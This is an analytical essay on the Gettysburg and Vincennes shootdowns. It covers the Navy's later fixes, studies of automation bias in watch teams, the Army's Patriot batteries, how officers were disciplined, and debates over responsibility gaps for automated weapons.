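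The investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors", possibly including fatigue, could have reduced the watch's understanding. The crew had just been fighting off a real attack and was unsure whether it had ended. The public evidence doesn't show how tired the watch was, or whether a rested watch would have done better with the same false information.

The fleet commander shared responsibility with the cruiser. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who held that post and endorsed the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw and back each other up better. Unlike anyone in the CIC at 11:25, a fleet commander could have delayed the strikes until the cruiser's crew had learned the plan, or given the air-defense role to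 another ship if one was ready.

### Changes since the shootdown

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. Officials told TWZ that the work included fleetwide fixes to the software behind the IFF problem. One said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of faults, so the work was evidently unfinished.

The Navy had also begun 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics and trains crews to use them. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so they could change their own practices. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for making sure future training includes lessons from accidents.

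When the Navy released the report, it did not publish results showing that these changes worked. Useful evidence would include how often Mode 5 replies now fail to appear and how often crews in exercises notice a failed identification system before firing. The number of initiatives and the amount of money do not show that a watch would now catch the same mistake. A period without another friendly-fire incident would not show this either, because such incidents were already rare.

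The software repairs address the most concrete fault and could protect aircraft even when a team is tired or badly briefed. A later fault could still hide friendly replies in a way the repairs don't catch, so crews also need a reliable way to learn what is broken when they take over the watch. For example, the outgoing identification supervisor could state which transponder modes are working, and the incoming supervisor could test them on a known friendly aircraft before taking over.

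Joint training may be harder to fix, since a lack of refueling ships cut the Gettysburg's exercise short. A senior official also told Breaking Defense that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, and that he could not be fully confident the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

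## Do these teams trust the automation too much?

Experiments show that people often follow an automated aid when it is wrong and overlook events it fails to announce. Most of the participants were students or pilots, and no public experiment appears to have measured these errors in a full Aegis watch team. The two Aegis shootdowns don't settle the question either, because the Vincennes's crew acted against correct recorded data in 1988, while the Gettysburg's crew believed a faulty picture in 2024.

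Automation bias can cause errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag) or of commission (following a wrong cue). Researchers call the opposite problem, ignoring a system that is right, disuse or algorithm aversion. For example, an identification supervisor might disregard a correct civil transponder reply because the equipment gave false readings the week before. Training has to allow for both, because teaching sailors to doubt their equipment may reduce errors of commission but increase disuse.

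### An aid that was usually right

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights alone, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red.

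Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly, calculated from Skitka's figures.

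| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid therefore missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so they have a perfect score in the third row.

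The aid still improved the total score by five events. It gained students about 0.13 of an event each time it was right and cost them about 0.51 each time it failed. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on a share of events, f, above the point where

0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.51 × f

which is about 20 percent. The students might have become more careful if the aid had failed that often. A warship also cannot add up errors in this way, because shooting at an airliner is far worse than responding late to a routine contact.

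On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They still relied on it too much, so a person can depend on a machine without trusting it very much. Checking the gauges took effort, and the joystick needed constant attention. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or who said they had handed responsibility to it, made more errors, with correlations between .44 and .66. Skitka's table and text are inconsistent about whether students who considered the aid more reliable made more errors or fewer.

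Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, even though they wrote in a questionnaire afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

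### Does a second person help?

Many people share the work of air defense on an Aegis ship, partly so that one can catch another's mistake. Skitka tested a simple version of this idea with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student worked the controls and the other did multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map.

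The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six, so an independent second observer should have made a noticeable difference.

One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. In earlier research that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Each student in a pair may have expected the other to check the gauges.

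NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with airline-type equipment and pairs of pilots, who also made errors of omission and commission. That study did not test pilots working alone, so the finding that pairs did no better than individuals comes from the study of students. The students had only a few minutes of practice, and the co-pilot in each pair had arithmetic to do.

Unlike these pairs, most watchstanders in a combat information center (CIC) have separate jobs, so an identification supervisor cannot assume that someone else is reading the transponder panel. This should reduce social loafing, but it also means nobody else may be looking when the supervisor makes a mistake. The experiment suggests that assigning a second person to watch the same display will not solve this alone. The second person needs a specific check to make, preferably using different data.

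### Training and accountability

The 144 students also received different instructions. One group learned that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Of the aid's six wrong directions, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively.

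Only the third group did significantly better, and its members still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions minutes after hearing about the problem. None of the training reduced errors of omission. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which had no effect on either kind of error.

Training may help more with errors of commission than with errors of omission because a wrong instruction appears at a particular moment and gives people something to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to keep watching everything. An air-defense coordinator in a CIC can learn to question a new "hostile" label, but learning to notice a track that the system never labeled is much harder.

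In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were for their decisions and found that it made no significant difference. A later analysis of the same data suggested that pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did better. But the researchers did not assign that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

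A person who only monitors an automatic process gradually loses track of the details needed to take over from it. Engineers call this being out of the loop. NLR (2014), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, describes it as a paradox in which automation both helps a crew with its work and separates the crew from it.

An operator who has plotted an aircraft by hand for ten minutes remembers that it took off from the carrier and turned south, and would be surprised to see someone label it a missile when it came back. An operator who only supervises finished tracks may first notice the same aircraft as a new "unknown" 20 miles away. To correct the label, that operator has to find out where the track came from, whether the radar lost it earlier and which systems have tried to identify it, and may have only a minute to do so.

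Automation can also make people less skilled at the task they have to take over. A 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed after inconsistent speed readings shut off the autopilot and the crew stalled the aircraft. Airliner automation prevents most stalls, so crews seldom have to deal with one.

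Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on these problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, in which people monitor a system too little. The review explains both mainly through attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. The students with joysticks were in that position, and so were the Vincennes's senior officers during the gunboat battle.

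If attention is the main cause, taking a task away from a busy operator may help more than telling the operator to be skeptical. That cause would also explain why the students found the work as difficult with the aid as without it, and why their steering did not improve.

How much to automate depends on the task. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites research that favors full automation for tasks that need no flexibility and have a low risk of system failure. Tracking a steady aircraft nearly fits this description, but deciding whether it is hostile does not, so a person has to stay involved enough to make that decision. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who sometimes switch off the automation to practice are probably better at monitoring it. A CIC crew could practice similarly on a quiet watch by identifying a few airliners without automatic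 identification, though nobody seems to have tested whether this would help in combat.

### Experiments on military decisions

More recent studies ask people to identify military targets with advice from an algorithm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers could see who switched from a right answer to a wrong one and who refused good advice.

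People who knew least about artificial intelligence (AI) were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

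The same pattern could affect a sailor who has just finished a short course on a new console and has rarely seen it fail. But the survey measured general knowledge of AI, and a sailor can know a lot about AI without knowing that the ship's transponder equipment drops replies.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgment, and their trust in the algorithm matched its quality better. The researchers think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it.

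Other differences could explain the result. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful. The cadets answered in May 2025, about two years after the public, and many people had gained experience with AI in between. The survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody had to take it while tracking other aircraft or after a night on watch. The cadets are future Army officers, few of whom will ever stand watch in a CIC.

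Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. In that research, people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The Navy's repairs since the Gettysburg incident should reduce mistakes overall, but crews may also be less ready for the next failure because they will have seen fewer failures.

### Does one label fit both shootdowns?

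Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry's evidence only partly supports this. Aegis recorded the climb and the civil transponder code, but it could not recognize types of aircraft and did not label this one an airliner.

A person can reject information only after noticing it. Captain Rogers and his force air-defense coordinator relied on a teammate's spoken report of the altitude, so their mistake was closer to trusting a person too much. The teammate misreported a correct readout, and that error fits disuse of the automation better.

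The crew also believed a machine that day when the identification supervisor accepted a stray military transponder reply, which resembles an error of commission. The clearest sign of excessive trust in Aegis came from another ship, USS Sides, whose captain deferred to the Vincennes because of its better radar.

The Gettysburg case fits automation bias better. The crew wrongly believed that Link 16 and identification friend or foe (IFF) were working, and they fired partly because no friendly reply appeared. The fit is imperfect because errors of omission usually lead people to do nothing.

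Whether the crew was biased depends on the definition. Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. The watch was biased by that definition, because it relied too much on the cruiser's unreliable IFF. But the operators who had just come on watch did not know the IFF was failing. The handover had not mentioned the fault, so they may have been reasoning well from bad information, and training on automation bias would not have told them about the fault.

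Alberdi and colleagues (2009) make a similar point about health care, arguing that terms such as "over-reliance" can misrepresent the cause of an error and lead organizations to the wrong remedy, usually more training or new procedures. On the Gettysburg, training could have encouraged operators to question the missing replies, but the software still would not have displayed them.

Expectation explains more of what the two crews had in common than trust in automation does. The Vincennes's crew expected a fighter, and the Gettysburg's watch expected no more friendly aircraft. Both crews accepted information that fit their expectations and gave too little weight to information that didn't, whether it came from a machine or a person. The same explanation fits USS Stark, whose crew expected the Iraqi Mirage to fly past. Sorting the cases by what the team expected and what its equipment showed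 makes it easier to see which explanation each supports.

| | Equipment mostly right | Equipment wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Team expects the right thing | An ordinary watch | A mistake here would point to automation bias |
| Team expects the wrong thing | Vincennes: expectation prevailed over the recorded data | Gettysburg: expectation and equipment pointed the same way |

Either expectation or too much trust in the automation could have led the Gettysburg watch to see a missile, so that case doesn't help decide between the two explanations. The Vincennes case favors expectation, but one case is very little evidence, and the ship's equipment also produced the misleading transponder reading.

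Expectation is also an easy explanation to reach in hindsight, because investigators knew how each event ended before they asked what the crew had expected. Researchers could test the idea in a simulator by briefing half of the watch teams to expect an attack and half to expect returning friendly aircraft, then making the IFF display fail for half of each group. If the briefing changed the number of wrong shots more than the fault did, expectation would be the larger problem.

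### The Army's Patriot batteries

The Army's Patriot air-defense system works much like Aegis. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without further human action. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy have governed similar systems differently.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries twice misclassified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Training emphasized rote drills over judgment. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures and found the system's operating philosophy, displays and software unsuited to the mission.

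In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, which requires human approval to engage. A person accepted the machine's wrong identification of a track and approved the engagement. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semiautomatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Navy practice puts more weight on human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several sailors usually help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when automatic functions are on. Kahn and colleagues also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that IFF equipment might not be working properly. They treat these practices as organizational protection against automation bias but do not claim that Navy practice is safe, since the Vincennes's crew made a fatal mistake under it.

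Their study appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on two American jets. The contrast between the services still holds in one respect, because the captain, not Aegis, decided to fire. But a human decision gave little protection when the information behind it was wrong. The Patriot operators who approved engagements in semiautomatic mode were in much the same position, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2003 accidents partly to failures in Patriot's own tracking and IFF systems.

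The 1991 manual supports the Navy's case less than it first seems to. It warned crews that IFF might fail and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this advice with broken IFF could easily shoot at its own returning fighters. The manual shows that an organization can teach people to doubt a system and still tell them to act on a missing reply. However, it is old, and there is no public evidence that the Gettysburg's watch had learned this rule.

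The threats each service faced may also explain part of the difference between them. Patriot crews in 2003 had to be ready for ballistic missiles, while Aegis crews often had more time to question an aircraft. By 2024, Aegis crews in the Red Sea faced ballistic missiles too. The number of accidents cannot show which approach is safer without comparable figures on how often each service's crews correctly held fire.

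ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues instead that the main risks come from design and that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The Patriot comparison is evidence against this, because two services gave people different roles in running very similar systems. The Gettysburg case partly supports it, because no operator could repair the faulty software from a console during an attack. But a warning at the change of watch would have required no design change.

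## Who answers for the team's mistakes?

The Navy ended two careers after the attack on the Stark, but no penalty stood for the Vincennes shootdown. It charged officers with crimes after the Fitzgerald and McCain collisions, and it has kept secret most of the discipline it imposed over the Gettysburg incident. The rule that a captain cannot delegate responsibility applied in every case, so it does not explain who the Navy punished.

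The Navy can try an officer by court-martial. A senior commander can instead hold a hearing and impose non-judicial punishment, usually a reprimand or loss of pay. A board of inquiry decides whether an officer may stay in the service. A secretary's letter of censure is a public rebuke that does not affect pay or retirement benefits.

| Post | Ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer | Stark | Reprimand; retirement at a lower rank |
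| Commanding officer | Vincennes | No disciplinary action |
| Commanding officer | Fitzgerald | Criminal charges, later dropped; censure; retirement at full rank |
| Commanding officer | McCain | Guilty plea to dereliction of duty; loss of pay and reprimand |
| Commanding officer | Gettysburg | Replacement in January 2025; any penalty withheld |
| Tactical action officer (TAO) | Stark | Reprimand; resignation |
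| Tactical action officer (TAO) | Fitzgerald | Criminal charges, later dropped; censure; honorable discharge |
| Force air-defense coordinator | Vincennes | Private letter of censure, later withdrawn |
| Second officer in the combat information center (CIC) | Fitzgerald | Criminal charges, later dropped; kept in the Navy |
| Executive officer | Stark | Letter of admonition |
| Executive officer | McCain | Non-judicial punishment and reprimand |
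| Officer of the deck | Fitzgerald | Guilty plea to dereliction of duty |
| Senior enlisted trainer | McCain | Guilty plea to dereliction of duty |
| Watchstanders | Gettysburg | Unspecified "accountability actions" |

Rear Admiral Sharp's inquiry recommended courts-martial for the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, and its tactical action officer, Basil Moncrief. The Navy set the recommendation aside after both men accepted responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Admiral Frank Kelso, the Atlantic Fleet commander, reprimanded them instead.

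Brindel retired as a commander, on a smaller pension, but the lower rank was not part of his reprimand. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that he had become a captain only that January, and the law required three years in that rank before he could retire with it.

### The Vincennes letter

General Crist issued his letter of censure to the force air-defense coordinator because Captain Rogers had trusted this officer more than anyone else to evaluate the air picture. Crist blamed the coordinator for not checking the false reports of a descent against his own readout before passing them on.

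Admiral Crowe disagreed. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry, he wrote that watch teams "train as a unit and function as a unit", so senior officers have to rely on their subordinates. He thought the crew had made errors but that nobody's conduct was culpable. He also objected that a non-punitive letter is supposed to be a private lesson that does not affect an officer's career, and the publicity had made that impossible. Defense Secretary Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on 19 August 1988, two weeks after Crist announced it.

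Crist had some reason to judge the coordinator more harshly than Rogers. Both men relied on a trusted subordinate, and neither checked the readout he had, but Rogers was fighting gunboats and had given the coordinator the job of evaluating the air picture. Crowe was right that nobody can check every report in a battle, but the coordinator needed to check only one number. Crowe also recommended that an air-defense coordinator confirm such reports in future. If the Navy had not yet made that check a clear duty, it is harder to blame the coordinator for omitting it.

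Officials also considered action against officers as senior as Rear Admiral Less, the task force commander, but rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster*. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The public record of discipline may be incomplete, because the government blacked out the first of the two actions Crist listed.

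### The prosecutions after the 2017 collisions

Two vice admirals first punished sailors from both ships without a trial and decided that the wrongdoing was not serious enough for courts-martial. Under pressure from Congress, Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, ordered a second review, ProPublica reported. In January 2018 Admiral James Caldwell, who led that review, charged three of the Fitzgerald's officers with negligent homicide. They were the captain, Commander Bryce Benson, who had been asleep in his cabin, and Lieutenants Natalie Combs and Irian Woodley, who had been on watch in the CIC, Combs as the TAO.

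A hearing officer recommended against trying the lieutenants. According to USNI News (2018), he found that poor performance was not inherently criminal. He also thought it unfair to prosecute them when the officer of the deck, who bore responsibility for the collision, had received a light punishment after pleading guilty to dereliction. Caldwell dropped all charges against Woodley. He also dropped the homicide charges against Benson and Combs, but still sent them to courts-martial for dereliction resulting in death and for negligently hazarding a vessel.

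Neither case reached trial. In December 2018 a military judge ruled that public statements by Richardson and his deputy gave the appearance of unlawful command influence, meaning words or actions by superiors that could sway the outcome. The judge later disqualified Caldwell from Benson's case for failing to stay impartial. The Navy dropped the charges in April 2019, though an official told Navy Times (2019) that the command influence dispute was not the reason. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer then censured both officers.

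Woodley's board of inquiry voted 3–0 that the Navy had not proved a basis for removing him. Military Times (2020) reported that Combs's board reached the same result in January 2020, although it judged her performance before the collision substandard. Because the criminal cases collapsed, no court decided when a CIC officer's failure to warn the bridge becomes a crime.

The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to dereliction under a deal that dropped a homicide charge, and lost $6,000 in pay. A chief petty officer admitted that he had not properly trained sailors on the steering system. The Navy also punished people higher in the chain of command. In August 2017 it removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin from command of the Seventh Fleet, to which both destroyers belonged.

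### What is public about the Gettysburg

Captain Justin Hodges, who had commanded the Gettysburg since February 2023, handed over to Captain John Lucas on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Air Force Times and TWZ write that he was "relieved", which can suggest a firing, but the Navy also uses the word whenever one officer takes over from another, as in its *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025).

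*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) says the ship's commander had finished his tour, though it calls a change-of-command ceremony at sea uncommon. The Washington Times notes that two years is a standard tour and that the redacted investigation report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. Kevin Eyer, the retired cruiser captain, wrote that the Navy did not remove him for cause.

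A routine handover seems more likely. When the Navy removed the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman in February 2025, it said it had lost confidence in him, and it made no such statement about Hodges. The lack of a statement isn't proof, though, because in September 2026 the Navy removed the captain of the destroyer USS Michael Murphy and confirmed this only when reporters asked, according to International Business Times UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment*.

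A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved" in the Gettysburg incident, but felt no obligation to publish them. Retired Commander Kirk Lippold, who was captain of USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know who answered for the Truman group's lost aircraft. Investigators found that aircrew accounts had reached social media partly because the group's own aviators saw no sign of accountability and feared another shootdown.

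### Should the captain answer for everything?

After almost any accident, each person involved can point to someone else who contributed. If the captain answers for everything, one person always has to explain an accident and has a strong reason to prevent the next. The captain also makes choices that nobody else aboard can make. In his letter to Benson, Spencer wrote that the captain had approved an inexperienced watch team and left it to cross busy waters at night. Benson could have ordered the executive officer or the navigator to supervise.

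Sanchez accepted this view at his court-martial. He said of the untrained 18-year-old at the McCain's helm, "I did not set the conditions for him to succeed. That's my job."

Benson's lawyer, Lieutenant Commander Justin Henderson, argued that Navy leaders wanted captains to be strictly liable, that is, whether or not they were at fault. He called the idea untenable and pointed out that the Navy had never tested it in court. The Navy also does not apply it consistently. Brindel lost his career after an attack that killed 37 of his crew, while Rogers received no penalty after his ship killed 290 people.

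The Navy also treated reliance on subordinates differently in the two cases. Some officials told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the Navy had to hold Brindel responsible because he had left the bridge and relied on his assistants' judgment. A year later, Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that a captain has to rely on his team. However, Rogers was in the CIC directing a battle, while Brindel was in his cabin. In practice, reviewers tested for fault by judging whether each captain had acted reasonably.

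A captain may therefore have to answer for everything that goes wrong on the ship, including mistakes that were not the captain's own fault. Answering means explaining what went wrong, correcting it and perhaps losing the command. Losing a command is fairly common. The Navy removed roughly 17 commanding officers a year between 2011 and 2021, according to its own figures reported in International Business Times UK. Criminal punishment requires stronger evidence of personal fault.

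### Should each watchstander answer for a task?

It seems fair to judge people on what they could control, and some mistakes are mainly the fault of the person at one console. Benson was in bed and could not track ships, and the TAO was responsible for making sure the CIC did. Rear Admiral Brian Fort's internal investigation, which Navy Times obtained, found "zero communication" between the Fitzgerald's CIC and the bridge team before the collision. Fort thought Combs, the TAO, had probably spent much of the preceding three and a half hours reviewing paperwork.

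But few tasks depend on one person. Fort also found that the CIC's main surface-search radar was degraded and that some sailors did not seem to know how to use their equipment. The officer of the deck never contacted the CIC during the watch. Combs's lawyer, David Sheldon, argued that she had neither set the schedule that reduced training nor let the ship sail with a poor radar. Those problems explain why the CIC's picture was bad, but not why nobody told the bridge.

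Blaming people for mistakes in their own tasks can also encourage them to define those tasks narrowly. If Eyer is right, the Gettysburg operator who pushed a button to report the jet's identity had done the task in a narrow sense, but preventing the shot required speaking up until the captain heard. Fear of punishment could also make people less willing to admit mistakes in a debrief, and the team training developed after the Vincennes depends on those admissions. The Navy could reduce both problems by punishing neglect but not honest misreadings, although the Vincennes coordinator's case shows that the two can be hard to separate.

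### Should the Navy answer as an institution?

Sanchez's lawyer, Commander Stuart Kirkby, blamed the Navy and Congress for the McCain's problems. The ship had about 300 sailors when it should have had 339. According to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*, Kirkby argued that Sanchez delayed calling his most experienced team to the bridge because the crew was overworked, and that a full crew would not have needed the extra rest. His argument is plausible, but other officers had recommended calling the team earlier even with the crew the ship had.

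Eyer makes a broader criticism in his Station HYPO article. He writes that in the 2000s the staff of the Navy's surface force spoke of "the sacrificial captain", because blaming one person stopped the public from asking harder questions and let everyone else go back to what they had been doing. In his account, the Gettysburg passed its pre-deployment training even though its performance would once have counted as a failure, and the Navy certified it because it had too few cruisers to send another. He also blames the Navy for the undisclosed software faults.

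Eyer writes that a captain bears ultimate responsibility, and that the crew failed to follow its own procedures and did not report that its Cooperative Engagement Capability, a second source of identification, was down. His evidence comes from unnamed sources, but the fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, which supports Eyer's main point.

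Blaming an institution can easily become too vague to change anything, because a cause such as a shortage of ships doesn't identify anyone to hold responsible. Blame is more useful when it identifies a decision and the person who made it, as Wikoff did. It should also identify who certified the Gettysburg and who approved its software for delivery, but public accounts do not name them. Nor do they show whether Wikoff's admission had any consequences for him.

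### Is there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap exists when it would be unfair to blame anyone for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it, which may be impossible once the machine changes its own rules. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argued that if a fully autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine.

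Aegis mostly avoids this problem because it follows fixed rules that the captain approves, and in both shootdowns the captain decided to fire. A harder case would be an engagement in Auto-Special, the mode in which Aegis fires without a new human order. Suppose the captain has tested the rule and the crew has checked that identification friend or foe (IFF) works, but a hidden software fault drops a friendly jet's reply and Aegis destroys the jet. If engineers knew about the fault and did not warn the ship, they would share the blame. If nobody could reasonably have found the fault, there would be a real gap in responsibility, like the one left by an undetectable crack in an aircraft's wing.

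The Vincennes looks more like a gap in responsibility, since 290 people died and Crowe found no culpable conduct. But several people had the means to prevent the deaths. The identification supervisor could have moved the range gate, and the force air-defense coordinator could have read the altitude. Any penalty that fitted one person's small mistake would seem trivial beside the deaths, but that does not mean nobody was at fault. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the captain's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's.

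In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no individual would be criminally liable. She proposed making states liable for the harm instead. In a partly similar settlement in 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims of Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such payments can compensate families even when no individual deserves punishment, but a crew or a software office cannot learn from them what it has to change.
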